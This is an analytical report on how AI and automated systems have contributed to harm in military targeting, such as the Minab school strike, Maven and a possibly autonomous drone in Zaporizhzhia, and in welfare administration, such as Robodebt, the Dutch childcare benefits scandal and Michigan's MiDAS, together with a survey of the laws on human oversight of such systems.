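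The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. If those images dated from about 2019, they should already have shown the walls and the playground, so their age alone doesn't explain the mistake. Somebody also had to check the images to see whether the site was still a naval facility.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. This left less time to finalise the targets. The Minab site was still wrongly classified as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, when it was entered into Maven with the other candidates. Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, but Maven reduced much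 of that work to several minutes.

Some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that supplying accurate data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its job, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added a function, apparently missing until then, that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

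A civilian-harm team, which maps where civilians live and work and suggests less dangerous ways to attack, might have caught the error. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, cutting several teams by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people in total. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such a review had become routine but wasn't mandatory, and the officials don't know whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

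Commanders can also order "target vetting", in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, which makes it harder to understand how this target was approved.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Reports differ on how many people died:

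- Bloomberg's later reports give more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- Its earlier report on the analyst gives nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children.
- CNN's figure is more than 170, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet.
- Kayhan's *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, from an Iranian state-aligned newspaper, gives 168 dead, about 120 of them pupils.

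In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Kayhan reports that the mission also found that the attackers knew there was a significant risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires. But the finding matters because an honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime. The Pentagon has declined to comment on the finding.

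Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials. The government hasn't publicly accepted this, and Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The investigator submitted the report in April. Members of Congress demanded its findings on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Also in July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

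In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report back until at least after the November midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes clauses in the House and Senate defence bills that would force its release. The House version gives the Pentagon 30 days after the report is complete, so the Pentagon could delay by saying that the investigation is still under way. Congress had not agreed on a final defence bill by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

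### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Reports agree that the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. They also agree that the drone hit a building beside a petrol station. It is harder to establish that software chose the target.

Most accounts of the Zaporizhzhia drone attack rely on a New York Times investigation. According to the summary in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and its software selected a target on the final stretch. With many earlier drones, an operator picked the target and AI only steered the drone towards it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The Zaporizhzhia drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon if its software chose the object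 to hit, even though people had chosen the petrol station.

The evidence for this varies in strength. Reporters saw small Nvidia computers inside two similar drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the hardware. The computers are cheap civilian products, so their presence shows that the drones could process images but not what they did with them. The drones also had no antennas for remote control. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that this proves little by itself, because a drone without antennas might follow a programmed route. The best evidence is an unencrypted module on which Ukrainian specialists found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system should recognise and attack.

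This makes autonomous targeting likely but not certain. The specialists work for one side in the war, and nobody has published an independent analysis of the code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that if the findings are confirmed, the attack would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

Even if they are, the AI's choice of target may not have caused the deaths. The drone failed to get round a building, and a human-piloted drone could have hit the same wall. Ukraine has also tested autonomous targeting. According to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, on the Ukrainian site Censor.net, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. That claim also comes from one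 side of the war.

### How much of the harm AI explains

Old data can cause a disaster like Minab without any AI. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA thought the building belonged to a Yugoslav military supply agency, and the databases that should have protected the embassy still had its old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target beforehand, but the attack went ahead. The analyst's note about Minab, 20 years later, didn't prevent the disaster there either.

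Correcting the database would probably have been enough to save the school, because the site would no longer have been listed as a naval facility. The staff cuts are a weaker explanation, because they removed a chance to catch the error, but nobody knows how good that chance was. But with one person left to do the checking, Centcom could not realistically have reviewed the whole list.

It's harder to say what Maven contributed. Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,000 combat sorties on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War without it, but their planners had had more than five months to prepare. Software that shortens the preparation also reduces the chance that somebody will notice an old entry. And if staff believed that Maven checked its own data, they had less reason to check it themselves. On the evidence so far, AI didn't create the mistake in Minab but probably made it easier to miss. The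 Pentagon's remedy is partly more AI, which could be sensible, because software that compared each target with a public map might well have found the school.

None of this shows how accurate Maven is. If the school had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the list would have been 99.9 per cent correct, and more than 100 children would still have died. But nobody has published a count of the mistakes on that list. The public mostly hears about errors that kill enough people to attract an investigation, and it can't work out an error rate from those.

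The Minab case doesn't involve much of a responsibility gap either. Officials described an accumulation of small decisions, and people made all of them. Some left the databases unconnected, Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams, and commanders approved the targets. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands", and it is much older than AI. Palantir and Centcom each had reason to think checking the data was somebody else's job. A clearer contract or better training could have prevented that misunderstanding.

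The Pentagon's report presumably explains much of this, but Congress and the public can't read it. That is the obstacle to accountability, and machine speed didn't cause the delay in the report's release. The new Congress can still demand the report and question the people responsible. Ukrainian investigators have no such power over the Russian officers who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia, so they have had to work from the wreckage.

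## What automated decisions by civil authorities have done

Civil authorities also act on bad data, usually without the time pressure or secrecy of military operations. In Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan, governments used software to help them accuse tens or hundreds of thousands of people of taking money they weren't owed. Some of this software was very simple. Australia's did little more than divide people's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight. Judges, auditors and inquiries have since examined many of the files, so outsiders know much more about these mistakes than about the ones in Gaza or Iran.

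### From case officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and has a lot of discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, an official types the applicant's details into a form and the software proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody looks at an individual case unless the citizen complains, and the most important staff are the designers and lawyers who turn the law into code.

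Over about 30 years, decisions on Dutch student grants passed from officials to computers. Officials used to estimate the incomes of shopkeepers with poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be unfair. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in enough detail for the computer to decide alone, and a person considered the application only if the student objected.

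Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce a fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, but the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Both systems processed routine cases quickly and still let people contact a human. They also removed some prejudice, since decisions no longer depended on an official's impressions, such as noticing that an applicant had come by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies which found that decisions complied with the law much better when software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where software supported only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. So an agency that leaves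 part of the decision to officials may make more errors than one that automates it completely, at least when the rules are clear and the facts are simple.

Automated decisions still involve discretion. Somebody has to decide what counts as income, or how to match one agency's records with another's, and that choice settles thousands of cases at once. The designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's mistake in reading a rule harms everyone the rule applies to, not just the people whose cases one official handles. It is also easier to fix, because one change to the code can correct every future case, provided that somebody finds the mistake and the agency admits it.

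### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law generally bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office recorded their income for the whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, began comparing the two sets of figures automatically to find people who were hiding earnings. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt.

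The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method. The software divided a person's annual income equally across the year's 26 fortnights and compared each result with the income she had reported. If the average was higher, it inferred that she had under-reported. Unless she sent evidence that proved otherwise, the department demanded its money back.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second. She claimed benefits only while she was out of work, and truthfully reported having no income.

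| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | Nothing |
| Income she reported | None, as she made no claim | Nothing |
| Income according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income she seemed to have hidden | Nothing | A$1,000 |

She therefore seemed to have hidden A$13,000. Under a hypothetical rule that pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The department would have demanded back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

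The errors didn't cancel out, because the software counted only fortnights in which the average was higher than the reported income. It gave her no credit for the months when she earned twice the average. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped.

The department had reason to know this. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating the average as proof of a debt.

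### Fewer checks and a reversed burden of proof

Officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her income was steady. They started only about 20,000 inquiries a year into mismatched income. By late 2016 the automated system was starting about that many a week. No department could have checked so many cases in the old way without far more staff.

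The scheme dealt with the shortage by making recipients do the checking. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that recipients had to show they didn't owe a debt, when the agency should have had to show that they did. Some of the alleged overpayments dated back to 2010–11. People who had thrown away old payslips, or whose employers had closed, could lose their case only because they had no documents. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017.

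Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, an average of at most about A$4,300 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that mothers told the royal commission about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

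Robodebt didn't make the state much stronger either. For a few years, the government could very cheaply demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, but it had no right to that money. It eventually cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and repaid what it had collected. The online part of the scheme worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer questions. The department had also overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, so the scheme was never going to save as much as promised.

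### Who knew that Robodebt was unlawful

A lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that debts calculated from averaged income might not comply with the law. In January 2015 the department told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then removed the references to averaging and new legislation from a draft briefing for the minister. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme that March, based on a paper that promised "no change to how income is assessed".

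In 2022, the government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence. It found that the paper was likely to mislead ministers who didn't know how the plan had developed, and that Withnell had meant to mislead them. Niu describes a similar problem, in which a leader approves a summary without knowing what it leaves out. Here, people had left out the important part, and no AI was involved.

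By the end of 2016 newspapers and claimants were attacking the Robodebt scheme. In 2017 Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about income averaging, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. He remembers thinking the government couldn't possibly have done it. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix it, but never took delivery of their critical report.

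The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also looked into Robodebt and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled his investigation. The Ombudsman was the kind of forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires, and he asked questions, but he couldn't judge the scheme properly without truthful answers.

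Claimants who appealed often did better, because many rulings by the lowest tier of the administrative tribunal rejected income averaging. But each ruling covered one person and the tribunal didn't publish them, so the department could lose a case, cancel that debt and keep using averaging against other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important rulings of this kind, which would let later claimants' lawyers rely on them.

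The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser on such questions, told the government in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. That November, the government stopped raising debts on averages alone and conceded a Federal Court case brought by a claimant, Deanna Amato. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who called the earlier ineffectiveness of the bodies that should have intervened "disheartening".

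Findings about individuals came later still. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which found in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because the law barred the use of their most important admissions in a criminal trial. It found that the other four had not acted corruptly. One of them was Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that the decision rejected key findings against him. However, the anti-corruption commission considered a narrower question than the Royal Commission did, because a minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without being corrupt.

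### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Robodebt, which had one central mistake, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had several. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model, its officials treated many parents as fraudsters, and a harsh reading of the law made small errors ruinous. People often blame the whole scandal on the model, partly because it was the newest part.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authorities' model scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether a parent had a second nationality. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3 per cent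 of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes below €20,000. Poorer families receive more of this benefit, so a mistake in their applications may cost the state more. That might justify checking their claims more often, but not assuming that they had cheated.

Officials examined the high-risk claims, and a high score alone didn't cancel a benefit. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, they hastily marked some of these claims as fraudulent. Because a person was involved, European rights against fully automated decisions could offer only limited protection. The tax authority also kept a separate blacklist of about 250,000 people. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and nobody was ever removed from it.

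Much of the financial damage came from how the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law. For years they held that parents who couldn't account for part of their childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and had no receipt for €500 could owe the full €10,000, even if the children had attended the nursery every day. The highest administrative court upheld such decisions until October 2019. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes the head of the Dutch data protection authority as calling the court's rulings against the victims "of an unprecedented seriousness".

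Even if the model had picked parents at random, the law would still have ruined many of them. If the law had required parents to repay only the missing €500, a biased model would still have unjustly put some groups through more checks, but this wouldn't usually have bankrupted anyone. Changing the law would probably have prevented more of the debt than removing the model, although removing the model would have made the selection fairer.

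Parents and their lawyers discovered the injustice first. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of one group of families in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, helped by two members of parliament, then uncovered much of the rest. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020, about seven years after introducing it. A parliamentary inquiry reported that December, and the government resigned the following month.

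The resignation was a serious political consequence, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, was back in office with a new government a year later. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors decided not to bring criminal charges against the tax authority. A second parliamentary inquiry, into the wider history of Dutch fraud policy, concluded that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice", according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

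The scandal did not end the use of similar systems. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the data protection authority, looking back on 2023, saw little improvement since the first parliamentary inquiry. In November 2024 the authority found that the student finance agency had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for students who wrongly claimed the grant for living away from home, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. This agency is the successor of the one that Bovens and Zouridis studied. The practice of paying girls less because they could sew had ended long before, but the agency's software scored students partly by the type of education they were in.

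### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for processing unemployment claims, in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with their employers' reports and treated many differences as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged earnings. It could spread a worker's pay evenly over three months and then accuse her of hiding income in weeks when she hadn't worked.

MiDAS then sent her an online questionnaire. Many people never saw theirs, because they had found jobs and no longer checked their unemployment accounts. If she didn't reply within about ten days, the system could decide by itself that she had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so a dispute over US$2,000 could become a debt of US$10,000 before interest. The state could then take the money from her wages or tax refund.

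Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong. A month later, the Associated Press (2017) reported on a separate audit by the Auditor General, which mostly concerned how the agency pursued employers. The AP also noted that the state had published at least five critical audits of the agency since 2011.

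A wider review in 2017 found that 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 accusations the computer had made alone were wrong. In about 22,600 other cases, where staff had played some part, the error rate was 44 per cent. Staff may have received easier or stronger cases, so the gap doesn't prove that their involvement halved the error rate. Adding a human reviewer and changing nothing else would still have left thousands of people wrongly accused.

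Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, about 18 months after MiDAS began. Later that year, the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan. Michigan's highest court did not confirm that victims could sue the state for damages until 2022, the same year the state agreed to pay them US$20 million. Michigan also awarded Deloitte a US$78 million contract to replace MiDAS, so taxpayers will pay for the new system as well as the settlement.

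### Newer AI in health care and asylum

These scandals all began before the current generation of AI. Newer systems can read a medical file or an interview transcript, which Robodebt could not do, but somebody still decides what they should look for.

*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes a new programme in Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. It pays companies that use AI to identify and refuse requests for treatment that the government considers wasteful. Critics call this a bounty on denying care. The government says that a clinician must approve any refusal and that patients keep their right to appeal.

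The payments may matter more than those safeguards. A company that earns money from refusals has a reason to choose software that produces many of them, and a patient who needs an operation soon may not be able to wait for an appeal. Schneier and Sanders point out that the government could use the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster. The government could pay companies for every correct decision, including approvals, and deduct money for each refusal that a patient overturns.

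A British trial of two AI tools for officials who decide asylum claims is a more hopeful example. The Home Office, which handles immigration, published the results in April 2025. One tool summarised interviews with applicants and saved about 23 minutes per case. The other searched official information about applicants' home countries and saved about 37 minutes. Officials still made the decisions, and applicants they refused could generally still appeal to a tribunal.

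About 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked proper references to the interview, and the Home Office removed those from the trial. In ordinary use, officials would have to spot such summaries themselves, and checking them against the full transcripts would take back some of the time saved. Working faster also doesn't show that officials made better decisions. A good test would compare how often tribunals overturn decisions made with and without the tools.

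It is hard to find clear evidence that recent AI has made such decisions more accurate. The older Dutch systems for grants and fines handled easier decisions, because a student's age and a car's speed are simpler to establish than whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth.

### How late the corrections came

| System | Start | Early warning | End of the main practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Government lawyer's advice in 2014 | November 2019 |
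| Dutch risk model and benefit recovery | Model in use from 2013 | Ombudsman's report in 2017 | Court changed its reading of the law in 2019; model stopped in 2020 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Lawsuit in April 2015 | Later in 2015 |

Lawyers and journalists were good at noticing patterns. Someone who receives one strange letter may assume she made a mistake, but a legal aid office that sees 50 in a month will suspect the sender. But journalists couldn't cancel a debt, and governments dismissed their stories for years.

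Auditors and ombudsmen could measure how often automated decisions were wrong if they had the case files. Michigan's review produced an error rate because reviewers reopened individual cases. Australia's Ombudsman relied on what officials told him and reached the wrong conclusion, which helped the department defend the scheme.

Judges had the most power, but they often used it late. An Australian tribunal could help only one claimant at a time, while everybody else went on paying. Dutch parents had a formal right of appeal, but it did little for them while the highest court agreed with the tax authority. Once the law was clear, governments could return money and cancel debts, but they couldn't give back lost homes or the years families had spent under suspicion.

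These delays happened mainly because officials hid legal advice, judges deferred to the tax authority, and ministers defended policies that were supposed to save money. They would have done the same with slower systems, but fewer people would have suffered. Over four years without correction, an official who makes one wrong decision a week harms about 200 people, while software that makes 500 a week harms about 104,000. Correcting the software in half the time would spare as many people as halving its error rate. Australia could have avoided the harm altogether, because a lawyer had warned the government about averaging before it sent the first letter.

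## What current rules require of states

Robodebt broke an ordinary law on how to calculate benefits, and that law didn't mention software. States also have rules written for autonomous weapons and automated decisions. Many of these depend on whether a person makes the final decision, so an army or an agency can sometimes avoid them by having somebody approve whatever the software recommends. European judges have begun to consider how heavily a decision relied on the software even when a person approved it, but most military rules still depend only on whether a person gave approval.

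| Rule | Whom it binds | Main demands | Who checks | After a breach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | All sides in an armed conflict | Distinction, proportionality and precaution | Armed forces, courts, UN inquiries | Compensation between states, war crimes trials | Anything outside armed conflict |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | More than 170 states | A legal check of each new weapon | The state that wants the weapon | No specific penalty | States outside the treaty, such as the US and Israel |
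| Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of War | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", testing, senior approval of some weapons | Senior Pentagon officials, who report to Congress | Internal measures | Cyber operations, mines, software that isn't part of a weapon |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Nobody, though more than 50 states endorse it | Training, testing, senior oversight | Nobody | Criticism | Very little |
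| EU data protection regulation (Article 22) | Companies and public bodies | No serious decision by software alone, with exceptions | Data protection authorities, courts | Compensation, and fines that countries may waive for public bodies | National security; police have a separate law |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of "high-risk" AI | Effective human oversight | National regulators | Fines, with the same option for public bodies | Military, defence and national security uses |
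| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Testing, oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI | Each agency's AI chief, the budget office | The agency must stop using the system | National security systems |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Impact assessment, explanation, a human decision in serious cases | The Treasury Board | Administrative measures | National security systems, in the original version |

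### Humanitarian law and weapons reviews

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Humanitarian law covers both these weapons and air strikes that software only recommended. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Of the binding rules in the table, only this one plainly applied to the strike on the school in Minab, and the UN mission concluded that the United States had broken it.

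The rule is hard to enforce. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court, so the United States would probably have to bring any prosecution itself. An individual officer also has a defence, because "feasible" means what was practicable in the circumstances. If her superiors gave her 86 seconds and an old database entry, she may have done everything she could. The state can still be responsible for organising the attack that way, but Iran would need a court with jurisdiction over the United States to establish that responsibility.

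Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The state that wants the weapon does the review itself and doesn't have to publish the result.

These reviews suit weapons that stay the same. A lawyer who has approved a rifle can assume that the next thousand rifles will behave like it, but a software update may change which objects a drone attacks. The lawyer must then decide whether the updated drone is a new weapon. Since the Pentagon wants suppliers' latest AI models within 30 days of release, that question could come up several times a year.

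A reviewer may also have to answer quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on anti-drone weapons. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. The rules on when troops may fire don't change. Speed matters because soldiers without these weapons may die in a drone attack. But the memorandum also makes refusal more work, and extra work is one of the pressures that lead reviewers to approve cases they doubt.

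### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American rules on autonomous weapons date from November 2012, when Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

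This doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though people often think it does. In 2018 the US government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, and that the right level of judgement could differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can exercise the required judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic mode for a good reason therefore complies. A commander who releases a drone to hunt for tanks in a desert might also comply, if she understands how it works and uses it within the law of war.

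The more demanding parts of the directive concern testing and approval. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from the operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must test it again. Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, and defences like Phalanx don't normally require it.

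Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported. Congress has since required the Pentagon to send it a yearly report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, and to notify it of waivers and changes to the directive. Congressional committees are a forum in Bovens's sense, since they can question the officials and cut their budget. Voters can't judge how well the committees oversee the Pentagon if the reports stay secret.

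The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version since then.

The memorandum is more specific about controlling suppliers than about controlling AI systems. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's approval. Commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties, but the memorandum doesn't explain how anyone would hold them to this, and it states that nobody can enforce it in court. It also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject, whose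 accompanying guidance listed forbidden uses of AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the new memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum's defenders could point out that the Constitution and existing privacy laws still apply, whatever a memorandum contains.

The Pentagon is already planning for less human involvement in targeting. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without an announcement. In it, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and accepts that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines,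 but doesn't provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that is true, current practice is stricter than the directive requires, and the Pentagon could relax it without breaking its own rule.

### Why decision-support systems mostly fall outside

International talks use a definition that resembles the Pentagon's. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by a group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target", all three without human intervention.

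The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia probably meets this definition. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, does not, because it only identified men for other people to attack. Maven does not meet it either, although it helped prepare an entire opening day of attacks. Rules that use this definition can therefore cover a single drone but not software that puts a thousand people on a target list.

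The American directive has a similar gap. It treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and an officer who approves a name on Maven's list has arguably selected it. If so, the missile needs no senior review as an autonomous weapon. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven itself.

There are sensible reasons to draw the line there. A definition that covered every program used in targeting would include digital maps and spreadsheets, and governments that can't agree on rules for drones would be unlikely to agree on rules for those. Humanitarian law also still binds a person who approves a strike.

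But under this definition, an army can avoid the rules by keeping a human approval, however brief. If a force cuts the time for each approval from ten minutes to ten seconds, its officers have very little control over what they attack, yet the system still doesn't count as an autonomous weapon. Removing the approval entirely would change little in practice, but the rules would then apply.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes updating the definition to cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. CSIS would treat this AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, and also wants armies to build such software into their doctrine and training. Some lawyers reach a similar result through Article 36, which covers a new "means or method of warfare" as well as a new weapon. The phrase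 could include software that chooses targets, though states disagree about how far it extends.

Only non-binding texts clearly cover decision support. The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 expressly includes it, and endorsing states promise to train people well enough to reduce automation bias. Among US allies, The Cove quotes British policy on "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases limits how many targets an officer may approve in an hour.

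The UN General Assembly has also passed resolutions on military AI in general. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that one passed in committee in 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the previous year's version, voted against this one because it thought the text might lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path".

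### The First Committee vote and the Geneva conference

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol.

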